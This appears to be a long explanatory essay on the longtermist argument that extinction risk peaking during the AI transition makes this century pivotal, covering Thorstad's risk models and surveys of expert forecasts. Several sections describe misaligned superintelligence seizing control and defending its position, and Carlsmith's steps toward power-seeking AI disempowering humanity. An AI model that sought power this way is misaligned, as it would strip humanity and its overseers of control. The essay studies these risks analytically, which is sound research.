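# Extinction risk concentrated in the AI transition as a reason to think this century is pivotal

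## The claim that an AI-driven peak of risk makes this century pivotal

Longtermism is the view that actions matter largely through their effects on the far future, because most of the people who will ever live may live then. Some longtermists also expect the risk of a disaster that destroys humanity, or ruins its prospects for good, to peak while people are developing very powerful AI. They say that if humanity gets through this period, AI that serves human ends will keep the risk very low from then on, and that if humanity fails, the loss will be permanent. The people alive during this period would then have more power over the future than almost anyone who comes after them.

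### From Sagan's time of perils to AI

The idea of a peak of risk predates its AI version. In *Pale Blue Dot*, the astronomer Carl Sagan (1994) imagined a course of events that many planets might share. Life evolves, intelligence appears, and science gives the inhabitants the power to save and take lives on a new scale. Some civilisations then limit their use of this power and pass safely through "the time of perils", while others perish. Sagan thought that Earth had recently entered this stage. He noted that chemists invented CFCs in the 1920s and 1930s, but nobody discovered until 1974 that these gases damage the ozone layer. Physicists built nuclear weapons in 1945, but scientists did not understand the global effects of a thermonuclear war until 1983. He expected other dangers, perhaps worse ones, from technologies then under development.

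The same burst of technology that made humans the first species able to wipe itself out also produced rockets, which made them the first able to live on other worlds. Sagan estimated that a random moment in Earth's history would have less than one chance in ten million of falling in these few centuries. "Our leverage on the future is high just now", he wrote. He proposed settling many worlds with self-sufficient communities, so that a disaster on one would probably leave the rest untouched.

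The philosopher Derek Parfit came to a similar view. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he wrote that "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history", and in the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011) that "we live during the hinge of history". William MacAskill noted in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* (2020) that Parfit asserted this in his written work without arguing for it. Parfit did give an argument in a 2015 talk in Oxford. He said that asteroids and other dangers could end human history while everyone lives on one planet, so the period before people spread out is the most dangerous. If humans are also the only intelligent beings in the observable universe, he added, this may be the critical period in the history of the universe. Like Sagan, Parfit held in the third volume of *On What Matters* (2017) that descendants who spread through the galaxy could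 end the risks to humanity's survival.

AI became prominent in this argument gradually. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) warned that humankind "may be rapidly approaching a critical phase", and he thought nuclear war and asteroid strikes "mere preludes" to the dangers of the twenty-first century. Yet when he listed the ways intelligent life might come to a sudden end, roughly in order of probability, a badly programmed superintelligence (an AI far more capable than humans) ranked fourth, behind nanotechnology in malicious hands, nuclear war and the shutdown of a simulation we might be living in. Twelve years later he devoted a book, *Superintelligence*, to AI, and wrote in its preface that, whether humanity succeeds or fails, this is probably "the last challenge we will ever face". In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the total existential risk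 for this century at about one in six. By MacAskill's summary, almost two-thirds of that came from misaligned superintelligence, meaning one whose goals conflict with those of humans.

This shift undermined the earlier argument that settling space would end the danger. Distance protects people from an asteroid, but MacAskill points out that a hostile superintelligence would find it little harder to kill everyone in two planetary systems than in one. Defenders of the AI version therefore rely mainly on AI for safety. The researcher Carl Shulman, who counts space settlement as only one protection among several, expects aligned AI to block threats from misaligned AI and to enforce treaties against catastrophic war for as long as anyone wants to keep them. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, argued in a series of blog posts on "the most important century"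 that digital people or misaligned AI could found very stable civilisations whose values never change and which could fill the galaxy for billions of years.

In *The Hinge of History*, Peter Singer (2021) noted that Karnofsky's view resembles Parfit's. He warned that people who judge present problems only by their bearing on extinction risk may come to think those problems tiny, and may excuse almost anything that improves the odds of survival. He recommended reducing the risk in ways that also help people alive today, such as expanding education and reducing poverty, which would be worthwhile even if this century were not pivotal.

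### What the terms mean

An existential catastrophe is an event that kills off humanity, as an engineered pathogen might, or permanently and drastically destroys its potential. A worldwide tyranny that never fell would count, but Bostrom did not count a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade, because humanity could eventually recover. Humanity will die out at some point, if only because of the heat death of the universe, and the philosopher Hilary Greaves notes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that the catastrophe lies in dying out early.

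Risk per century, which statisticians call a hazard rate, is the probability of an existential catastrophe during a century, given survival to its start. Ord estimates it at one in six for the present century. Long-run survival depends on the risk in every century, so we can infer little about it from the figure for one. If every century carried a risk of one in six, the chance of surviving ten in a row would be (5/6)¹⁰, or about 16%.

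Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Systems that could do nearly all scientific and engineering work would probably qualify. The AI transition is the period from the arrival of transformative AI until the world it produces has settled into a lasting form. For example, if such systems arrived in 2035 and a stable order formed by 2060, either under a treaty that AI systems enforce or under the rule of a single AI, the transition would have lasted twenty-five years.

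Influence, which MacAskill calls "influentialness," measures how much expected good a person can do by spending a unit of resources directly at a given time. He chose this definition to help decide whether someone who cares impartially about the long run should try to do good now or invest and leave the money to like-minded successors. At a real return of 5% a year, a sum grows about 17,000-fold in two centuries, so anyone who spends today needs a reason, such as unusually good opportunities. In the economist Philip Trammell's model of giving over time, influence is the scale factor for the opportunities available at a given moment, and the good a donor does also depends on the amount spent and how fast returns diminish.

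Several consequences are easy to miss:

- Influence concerns what people could do, whether or not they do it. A person in 1910 who knew what Hitler would become, and could have talked him out of politics, had great influence even if she kept silent.
- It depends on knowledge. A hunter-gatherer who could have shaped the whole human future, but had no means of knowing it, lived at what MacAskill calls a pivotal time and still had little influence.
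- The probabilities in "expected good" are our own. If we have a 60% chance of choosing the right use for some money and our successors would have an 80% chance, we should pass it on, and should accept a loss of up to a fifth of the value at stake to do so.
- Only direct spending counts. Otherwise earlier people would nearly always come out ahead, since they could invest and hand a larger sum to whoever had the best opportunities.

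Influence also varies between people who live at the same time. A farmer in a poor rural district may have no access to the opportunities that a foundation in a rich city has, so MacAskill defines influence for a particular person at a particular time. He then examines the strong claim that we are among the very most influential people ever, out of an astronomical number who will live, and finds it improbable.

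### Two worldviews and how the AI argument combines them

The Time of Perils view, one of two pictures of history that MacAskill says could lead someone to that claim, starts from extinction risk. On this view, nuclear weapons gave humanity the means to destroy itself and synthetic biology will add to them, but within a few centuries people will be wise enough to manage their technology or will have spread to other planets. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, turned this into the hypothesis that risk stays high for several centuries and then drops to a low level if humanity survives them.

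The Value Lock-In view holds that somebody will soon invent a technology that lets the agents alive at the time keep their values in force indefinitely, and so direct the rest of civilisation's future. MacAskill associates it above all with Bostrom and with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. In their scenario, an AI improves its own intelligence, uses the gain to improve itself further, and surpasses humanity combined, perhaps within days or weeks. If its makers have aligned it with human values, human preferences determine what happens to every resource in the reachable universe; otherwise, the AI's own goals do.

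A peak in extinction risk and a lock-in of values could each happen without the other. Humanity might survive a century of engineered plagues and reach safety with its values still changing as they always have. A lock-in might also come with almost no danger of extinction, and the people alive at the time would still be pivotal because they would decide whose values last.

The AI argument draws on both. As in the Time of Perils, a high peak of risk is followed by a long safe period, which makes surviving the peak so valuable. Lock-in explains why that period would be safe, because an aligned superintelligence, one that reliably acts on the goals its makers or humanity intended, could suppress new threats for as long as it lasted. Lock-in also explains why failure would be permanent, since a misaligned superintelligence that had taken control could protect its position in the same way. Surviving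 a pandemic or a nuclear war, by contrast, does nothing in itself to prevent the next one.

### The argument in five premises

Laid out step by step, the argument runs as follows.

1. Risk per century is far higher during the AI transition than it was before. This rules out a level line, on which AI is one more hazard of about the same size as those that people already live with. Had the Cold War been just as dangerous, for instance, the AI transition would not stand out from the decades before it.

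2. The transition is short, a matter of decades or at most a century or two. A perilous period of a thousand years would break the inference. At one in six per century humanity would have only the 16% chance of reaching its end, so a person who helped it through the first hundred years would mostly have delivered it to the next danger. People in each of the other nine centuries would also have much the same opportunity to help.

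3. If humanity survives the transition, risk falls to a very low level and stays there. The risk per century that remains, from all sources, is the post-transition risk, written r_l. The premise excludes a world in which risk stays high for ever, where, as MacAskill remarks, we should not expect a very long future, and the main ground for thinking it enormously valuable to prevent extinction now disappears. It also excludes a second and higher peak, say from a weapon that nobody has yet imagined, since the people who faced that one might matter more. Thorstad's models tie the value of reducing risk today to this premise and to the shortness of the perilous period.

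4. The bad outcomes are final. Mathematicians call a state that a system can enter and never leave an absorbing state, and extinction is the plain case. The premise excludes disasters that leave room for recovery: a collapse of civilisation after which survivors rebuild over some thousands of years, or a seizure of power by AI systems that humans later reverse. After either of those, later generations would get another chance, and the influence of the generation that failed would shrink accordingly.

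5. People alive during the transition can change the risk. A peak that nobody can affect would be of historical interest only, in MacAskill's phrase, however high it rose. Because influence depends on knowledge, the premise also excludes a generation that could in principle lower the risk but has no idea which actions would do so.

From these premises, defenders conclude that people alive during the transition are far more influential than people who live later. If the transition goes well, later people will have little risk left to remove, and if it goes badly, they will not exist or will have no power to change course. Comparing people alive during the transition with earlier people also requires some history. Bostrom provides part of it when he remarks that before the mid-twentieth century there were probably no significant existential risks apart from a comet or asteroid impact, and certainly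 none that people could have done anything about.

The claim about this century depends on when human-level machine intelligence arrives, but none of the five premises gives a date. In the passage MacAskill quotes from *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gave it a sizeable chance of arriving by the middle of the century and some chance of arriving much later. If it were due in 2400, the same premises would make the twenty-fifth century pivotal, and an altruist today would have a reason to save resources for the people who would live through it.

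## How later risk sets the value of reducing risk now

How much it matters to survive the AI transition depends on how long humanity would last afterwards. Ord built a simple model of this, as did Adamczewski (2017) in *The expected value of the long-term future*. The philosopher David Thorstad extended the model in the 2022 working paper that defined the time-of-perils hypothesis, and again in a revised version, *High risk, low reward*.

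### Constant risk

The simple model has three assumptions. Every century of human existence has the same value, v. The risk per century, r, never changes. Every existential catastrophe kills everyone, so nothing of value follows it.

A century counts only if humanity survives to its end. The first century therefore adds v(1 − r) to the expected value of the future, the second adds v(1 − r)², the third v(1 − r)³, and so on without end. The terms shrink by the same factor each time, and they sum to

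v(1 − r)/r

At a constant risk of 20% per century, a little above Ord's estimate for this century, the entire future is worth 4v. At 0.1% it is worth 999v. The values differ so much because the risk compounds. Humanity has about two chances in ten billion of lasting a hundred centuries at 20%, compared with a 90% chance at 0.1%. The Earth could stay habitable for another billion years, but at the higher risk this adds almost nothing to the future's value, because humanity would almost certainly die out long before then.

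Now suppose that someone reduces this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later centuries as they were. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Survival brings the value of the century itself, v, and then a future worth v(1 − r)/r, which together come to v/r. The gain is the product:

fr × v/r = fv

The risk r cancels out because a higher risk leaves more to remove but a proportionally shorter expected future to save. Halving this century's risk from 20% to 10% is worth half a century of human life, and so is halving it from 2% to 1%. Even eliminating this century's risk would add only v, the value of one century.

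That is still a lot, since v covers the lives of billions of people. But it is far too little to support the claim by Bostrom and others that reducing existential risk is astronomically more valuable than reducing poverty or disease. Thorstad gives the example of an action that lowers this century's risk by a trillionth. On the simple model, that action is worth a trillionth of a century of human existence, which may be less than the value of lifting several people out of poverty.

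### A perilous period followed by a safe one

To represent a time of perils, let the risk stay at r for N centuries and then drop to the post-transition risk, r_l, for good. People who reach the safe period have a future worth

V_SAFE = v(1 − r_l)/r_l

which is the simple formula with r_l in place of r. Cutting this century's risk by the fraction f is then worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + r(1 − r)^(N−1) f V_SAFE

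The first term covers the perilous centuries. If the danger lasted forever, the gain would be fv, as before. The bracket removes the part that would come after century N. This term can never exceed fv, so it is always small.

The second term covers the safe period. The action raises the chance of surviving this century by fr. Humanity then has probability (1 − r)^(N−1) of surviving the other N − 1 perilous centuries to reach the safe period, which is worth V_SAFE. Thorstad calls this term the crucial factor, because any astronomical value has to come from it.

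If r = 20%, f = 10%, N = 2 and r_l = 0.1%, the first term is 0.036v (0.1 × 0.36v) and the second is about 16v (0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 999v). The table gives Thorstad's results for other values of N and r_l, with r and f unchanged.

| Post-transition risk per century | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
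| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

(The prose of *High risk, low reward* puts the case of N = 2 and r_l = 0.1% at 160 centuries, but that is the figure for 0.01%.)

The gain is therefore astronomical only if the perilous period is short and the risk after it is very low. Each tenfold fall in r_l multiplies V_SAFE by about ten, while each extra perilous century at 20% risk multiplies the crucial factor by 0.8. If the perilous period lasts fifty centuries, the action is worth a tenth of a century even with a post-transition risk of 0.01%, the same as on the simple model.

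Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. Each can expect a long and happy life if they survive. The first has a 64% chance of surviving and good reason to spend heavily on staying alive. The second has less than one chance in 10³⁵ of surviving and would do better to make their remaining time as happy as possible.

Thorstad concludes that, on most assumptions, believing in a high risk today weakens the case for reducing it. He remarks in a later paper that many people in these debates may have been arguing for the other side. Under his formula, however, a higher risk strengthens the case when the danger is brief. For a fixed f, the crucial factor is largest when r equals 1/N. If the peril lasts ten centuries, raising the risk above 10% per century lowers the gain. If it lasts one century, the gain keeps rising with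 the risk. With r_l at 0.1%, a 10% relative cut in this century's risk is worth 2v when that risk is 2%, and 20v when it is 20%. The AI argument assumes a short transition, so on that argument a person who thinks the transition is very dangerous has more reason to work on making it safer.

The same formulas give the value of ending the danger sooner. With a 20% risk per century and r_l at 0.1%, the future is worth about 641v if the danger lasts two centuries and 800v if it lasts one. Ending it a century earlier is worth about ten times as much as cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, provided that hurrying adds no risk.

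### How low the later risk must be

At a low constant risk of r per century, humanity can expect to last about 1/r centuries. A post-transition risk of 1% per century gives an expected lifespan of about 10,000 years, and 0.1% gives about 100,000. Both are shorter than the time *Homo sapiens* has already existed. An expected lifespan of a billion years, the scale of future that Bostrom and MacAskill describe, requires a risk of about one in ten million per century, which is two million times lower than 20%. Even then, humanity would have only a 37% chance of reaching the billionth year.

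With r_l that low and two perilous centuries at 20% risk each, the 10% cut would be worth about 160,000v. It would still be worth about 2,900v with twenty perilous centuries, but less than 4v with fifty. A safe enough future can keep the value of the cut high if the perilous period is fairly long, but not if it lasts several thousand years.

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, uses figures like these to criticise a calculation by Bostrom. Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth for a billion years, or 10¹⁶ lives in all, and inferred that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives. Thorstad objects that the risk in this calculation is cumulative, meaning the chance of a catastrophe at any time in those billion years. For humanity to have even a one-in-a-hundred-million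 chance of surviving all ten million centuries, the risk in each century would have to be at most about 1.8 in a million (Thorstad's own figure is 1.6). That is roughly a hundred thousand times lower than the usual estimates for this century. People today can affect the risk in nearby centuries, but it is hard to see how they could control it a million centuries from now.

If risk collapses after a short period of peril, much of this objection goes away, because nearly all of the cumulative risk then falls in centuries that present people can affect. Thorstad accepted this in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum. Bostrom's arithmetic is roughly right if the third premise of the AI argument holds, and badly wrong if risk stays near its present level.

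### Changing the other assumptions

Comparing equal fractional reductions may be unfair, since halving a 20% risk is probably harder than halving a 2% risk. Thorstad therefore also calculates the value of lowering the risk by a fixed number of percentage points. On the simple model, removing an amount f from the risk is worth fv/r, so a higher estimate of the risk actually weakens the case for reducing it. Taking a tenth of a percentage point off a 20% risk is worth 0.005v, while taking it off a 0.2% risk is worth 0.5v, a hundred times as much.

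This penalty disappears if only one century is perilous. Cutting that century's extinction risk by one percentage point raises the chance of reaching the safe period by one percentage point, however high the risk was. At r_l = 0.1%, that reduction is worth 10v.

Later centuries may also hold more value than this one, because more people live in them or people's lives are better. The table uses Thorstad's formulas to show the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk if risk never falls in later centuries.

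| Value of the i-th century from now | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 0.2% per century |
|---|---|---|
| v (no growth) | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| i × v | 0.5v | 50v |
| i² × v | 4.5v | 49,950v |
| i³ × v | 60.5v | 75 million v |

The cubic case would fit a civilisation that spreads through space in all directions at a steady speed, since the volume it occupies grows with the cube of time. With growth, the gain from reducing risk now can exceed one century's value, and at low risk it can become astronomical even without a time of perils. But the faster the growth, the more a high risk reduces the gain. Raising the risk from 0.2% to 20% a century divides the gain by a hundred in the linear case and by more than a million in the cubic one. The 60.5v figure also depends on cubic growth starting at once, but at 20% risk a century, a civilisation would probably not survive long enough to settle many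 stars.

If value grows exponentially, the model can give the future an infinite expected value. At a risk of 20% per century, this happens when value grows by 25% or more per century, which is less than 0.25% a year. Thorstad does not believe that growth will continue forever. He calculates that if income per person kept rising at 2.1% a year, it would pass 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries.

People alive now may also be able to lower the risk in later centuries. Removing all risk for the next N centuries adds only N times v if the risk then returns to its old level. Cutting it by the fraction f in every future century is worth (v/r) × f/(1 − f). If r is 20%, a permanent cut of a tenth is worth five-ninths of v, and a permanent cut of nine-tenths is worth 45v. The gain grows without bound as f approaches 100%. But to make the future worth 10,000 centuries, someone would have to remove 99.95%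 of the risk permanently, which amounts to ending the time of perils by a single act. Thorstad knows of no proposed intervention that would permanently eliminate risk. Defenders of the AI argument think that building an aligned superintelligence would come close. Thorstad sets that possibility aside in the paper and argues only against other reasons for expecting the danger to pass.

### The other risks that remain

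The second mistake Thorstad describes is to ignore background risk, the danger that remains when people reduce only one risk. His example is a 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of the value of spending $250 billion on protection against biological disasters. They assumed that the money would reduce the risk of a biological extinction by 1%, and that without such an extinction ten billion people would live on Earth for a million years. One of their three methods of estimating the biological risk gave a cost of $18 to $50 for each year of life saved.

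Thorstad kept Millett and Snyder-Beattie's figures and added a total existential risk of 20% per century. The people the programme saved would then probably die in another catastrophe before long, so the cost per year of life rose to between $7,100 and $20,000. Millett and Snyder-Beattie had also assumed that the spending would lower biological risk in every century. When Thorstad confined the effect to this century, the cost reached $35,000 to $100,000. Their most pessimistic estimate of biological risk was much higher, at 2% per century. With that estimate, the cost rose from 12.5 cents to $50 when he added the 20% total risk, and to $250 when he also confined the effect to this century. Thorstad puts the best global health programmes at about $100 per year of life.

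With a total risk of 1% rather than 20%, the cost estimate stays at $18 to $50 if the programme works in every century but rises to $1,800 to $5,000 if it works only in this one. Much of Thorstad's correction therefore comes from limiting the programme's effect to this century.

Thorstad grants that background risk matters less if it will last for only a few centuries. Putting the 2% biological risk into his time-of-perils formula, with a total risk of 20% for two centuries and 0.1% afterwards, reduces the $250 figure to about $1.60, even though the programme lowers the risk for only one century. The effect of background risk thus depends largely on what happens to it later. If aligned AI removed the threat from other AI systems but engineered pandemics still carried a risk of 1% per century, the safe period would be worth at most 99v.

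The third mistake Thorstad identifies concerns the size of v. He objects to estimates that assume the Earth or the galaxy will hold as many people as it could support. Birth rates have fallen below replacement in most rich countries. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculated that if the worldwide rate settled at 1.66 children per woman, only about twenty to thirty billion more people would ever be born, even with no existential risk. In that case V_SAFE would be small however low r_l fell. The third premise requires a future population that is large as well as safe, and Thorstad suggests that digital minds built to value expansion may be more likely than humans to produce one.

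He makes a similar correction to a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, in which humanity starts to settle the stars after a thousand years, expanding at a tenth of the speed of light. Tarsney compared spending a million dollars on survival with spending it on global health, and found that spending on survival is better if later extinction risk is below about 1.34% per century. Thorstad adds a pause of a thousand years at each new planet while the settlers build up a population, which lowers the threshold to about 0.145%.

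### Risk that declines gradually

The discussion so far has assumed that the risk falls in one step, which nobody expects literally. Thorstad says that a strongly declining risk gives the future "a time-of-perils like structure", and a simple calculation supports this. Suppose that the risk starts at 20% and halves every century. The risks over all centuries then sum to 40%, and humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. If the risk instead falls by a hundredth of its value each century, the risks sum to 2,000%, and the chance of surviving indefinitely is below one in a billion. A gradual decline therefore has to be fast, just as a perilous period has to be short, because otherwise the accumulated risk makes long-term survival very unlikely.

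A growth model that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in 2020 yields such a decline. In the model, society divides its workers between producing consumer goods, which raises existential risk, and producing safety, which lowers it. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their welfare and they have more to lose if civilisation ends, so the best allocation of labour shifts towards safety. Risk rises at first, perhaps for centuries, and then falls exponentially towards zero, which gives humanity a real chance of lasting billions of years. This result requires that consumption not raise risk much faster than safety work lowers it. Thorstad thinks the result depends mainly on the assumption that safety research cuts risk exponentially and fast. He considers the model one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but doubts that consumption causes the most serious risks.

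*The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* (Muñoz Morán, 2023), a technical report for Rethink Priorities, rebuilds the simple model in steps of a year rather than a century, so that it can handle actions whose effects fade. In one example, the annual risk is equivalent to 20% over the first century and is 0.01% after that, and the universe lasts 10,000 years. Halving the risk for the first five years is then worth about 28.6 years of a world like the present one.

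He also compared the value of cutting risk by one part in ten thousand for a year under several possible paths of future risk. With constant value, the cut was worth about eighteen times as much under a time of perils as under constant risk, but only 5% more under exponentially declining risk. We can learn little from this about declining risk in general, because the ranking depends on how fast he assumed risk declines and on the floor he assumed it approaches but never goes below. He also ran the calculation for only 120,000 years, and warns that stopping there can mislead in the declining case.

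Another of his paths has two "great filters", periods of high risk that are each followed by low risk. The second filter reduced the value of cutting risk now by a little under a fifth, so surviving the current peak can still be very valuable even if another comes later. Recurring peaks would reduce that value more. Suppose that the risk is 0.01% in most centuries, but each century has a 1% chance of a return to 20%. The average risk is then about 0.21% per century, and humanity can expect to last fewer than 500 centuries instead of 10,000.

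Value growth made a far greater difference than any of this. Under a time of perils, the same reduction in risk was worth about six million times more with cubic growth than with constant value. Duration also mattered, with a reduction that lasted fifty years worth about fifty times one that lasted a single year. Muñoz Morán doubts that many real interventions would have an effect for longer than fifty years, because political and technological change would weaken them or somebody else would have done the same thing later.

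### Not knowing the later risk

Nobody knows r_l, the post-transition risk, so the value of the safe period should be averaged over the possible risks. A small chance of very low risk can dominate that average. Suppose a person thinks r_l is 90% likely to be 1% and 10% likely to be one in ten million. The safe period is then worth about a million v on average, nearly all of it from the 10% chance of the lower risk. Calculating the value from her average risk of 0.9% would wrongly give about 110v.

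David Bernard's 2023 report for Rethink Priorities, *Charting the precipice*, argues that even a 10% chance that the AI argument is right could make reducing existential risk worth much more in expectation than other causes. But Bernard breaks it into eighteen premises that it may need, from the feasibility of advanced AI to the claim that the future will be good, and he thinks it reasonable to give the whole argument a low probability. Anyone relying on it alone would have to let probabilities below 1% guide their decisions, and perhaps accept bets on tiny chances of enormous gains, which many people find fanatical.

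Averaging over possible levels of later risk can fail to give a usable answer. Muñoz Morán proved that, for the kinds of value growth he considered, the expected value of the future is finite as long as the risk settles at some level above zero. In the forum discussion *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, a commenter replied that someone unsure of that level will get an infinite expected value if she gives enough weight to levels arbitrarily close to zero, even though the future is certain to have a finite value whatever the level turns out to be.

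In his forum comments, Thorstad objects that people assign these probabilities too easily. He holds that they should give an argument for the probability they assign to a model, and that anyone who expects risk to decline has to explain why it would if technology drives the risk and keeps advancing rapidly.

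## How much risk the AI transition holds, and for how long

The first premise of the AI argument requires the risk during the transition to be high, and the second requires the transition to be short. No AI system has caused an existential catastrophe, so the risk can't be calculated from past frequencies. The evidence is mainly people's judgements, along with trends in what AI systems can do. Published estimates run from almost zero to more than 90%. Some of that spread comes from disagreement about AI, but much of it comes from people answering questions about different events and periods.

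### Estimates made before 2023

In *The Precipice*, Ord put the total risk of existential catastrophe within a hundred years at one in six. That included about a one-in-ten chance from AI, one in thirty from engineered pandemics and one in a thousand from nuclear war. He based the AI figure on judgement. Experts at the time gave roughly even odds that AI would outperform people at almost every task within the century, and Ord thought it would not be very surprising if such systems then took control of the future.

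The philosopher Joe Carlsmith broke the question into steps in a 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. He estimated the probability that each of six things would be true by 2070, given the ones before it:

1. People can build, at an affordable cost, AI systems that plan, understand their situation and outperform skilled humans at important tasks (65%).
2. They have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems (80%).
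3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do, but still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
6. This disempowerment amounts to an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying the probabilities of these steps gives a risk of about 5%, or about 8% assuming people can build such systems by 2070. The method makes it easy to see where people disagree. Someone who puts the third step at 10% and accepts the rest gets 1.3%, while someone who puts the third, fourth and fifth steps at 80% each gets 25%. Multiplying many steps may bias the estimate downwards, because people often underestimate how much an early step would raise the odds of the later ones.

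Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 experts on various risks and 80 "superforecasters", people with strong records on short-range political and economic questions. Participants debated in teams, explained their forecasts in writing and revised them. The institute and Rose Hadshar later reported the results on AI. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction (a population below 5,000) by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, the medians were 12% and 2.13%.

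The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe of that size, but AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. So AI stood out as a threat to human survival even among the more sceptical group, though they put the risk far lower than Ord did.

Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 today, so the organisers rewarded participants for correctly predicting what the other forecasters would say. The participants who did this best gave lower risks than the rest. Among the AI experts, the top fifth put the risk of extinction at 0.24%, but that group was only five people. Skill at guessing other forecasters' opinions may also have little to do with skill at predicting the future. Hadshar and the institute also list much lower estimates, including Fodor's 0.0005% by 2120. All of these forecasts predate ChatGPT's release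 in November 2022.

### Estimates since then

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. One question asks what probability they put on "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of our species. In 2023 the median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). In the latest round, run in December 2024 and published in September 2026, the median rose to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the survey, adds that across three versions of the question combined, 51% of researchers put the probability at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

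In 2023, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 researchers who had published at leading venues, and about a tenth replied. Its researchers think that staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, since these companies now publish less. The question also sets no deadline, which is a larger problem for the AI argument. A researcher who thinks a catastrophe would come in 2035 and one who thinks it would come in 2400 could both answer 10%. The question combines extinction with disempowerment, as the definition of existential catastrophe does, so the answers reveal little about the probability of either alone.

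*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports a survey of 241 AI models from 33 developers. Their typical estimate was close to that of human researchers. This is weak evidence about the risk, because the models learned from what people have written on the subject.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, now regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the May and June 2026 survey, which asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the people alive within a five-year period. The survey described two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is still just a capable assistant in 2030, and in the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by then. The median expert gave a probability of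 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 with slow progress, and 1%, 5% and 10% with rapid progress.

The panel did not forecast extinction in these questions. The 2022 experts thought extinction was a quarter as likely as a catastrophe of this size, and applying the same ratio to the 10% would give about 2.5%. In the rapid scenario, the panel's median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. In the slow scenario, AI's share was about 30%. The panel's forecasts therefore give the first premise a fair amount of support if AI advances quickly and much less if it does not.

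People who work or have worked at AI companies have often given higher figures. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton called 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

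*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50%, with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if governments do not regulate AI and companies do not slow down together. A 10% risk within a decade is about 1% a year, while a 70% risk within three years is about 33% a year.

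These are the views of people who chose to speak. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that the non-profit Palisade Research, which interviewed Irving for a series, found interviewees through its staff's own contacts and admits that the sample is unrepresentative. Selection can have a very large effect on the answers. When the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience a version of the AI Impacts question, the median answer before the event was about 50%.

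Some alarming figures cover events much smaller than extinction and are weak evidence about extinction risk. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged in late 2025 that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of leading to a catastrophe within five years, but a million deaths or $100 billion in losses counted as a catastrophe. The 2026 panel gave a 62% chance to an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least fifty people or costs $100 billion.

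The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review backed by many governments and chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives no probability of its own. Its writers found that experts were deeply divided over how likely a loss of control over AI is. They judged that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities to cause one but were improving in relevant areas.

### Whether the risk peaks or only accumulates

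Forecasts with several deadlines show roughly when the danger is greatest, which a single forecast of 3% by 2100 does not. The table converts them into the average risk per year, given survival to the start of each period. In every row, "catastrophe" means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Forecasters and event | Up to 2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
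| Superforecasters in 2022, extinction | 0.00001% | 0.0015% | 0.007% |
| AI experts in 2022, extinction | 0.002% | 0.05% | 0.04% |
| Superforecasters in 2022, catastrophe | 0.001% | 0.04% | 0.03% |
| AI experts in 2022, catastrophe | 0.04% | 0.2% | 0.15% |
| Experts in 2026, catastrophe, slow progress | 0.02% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| Experts in 2026, catastrophe, rapid progress | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

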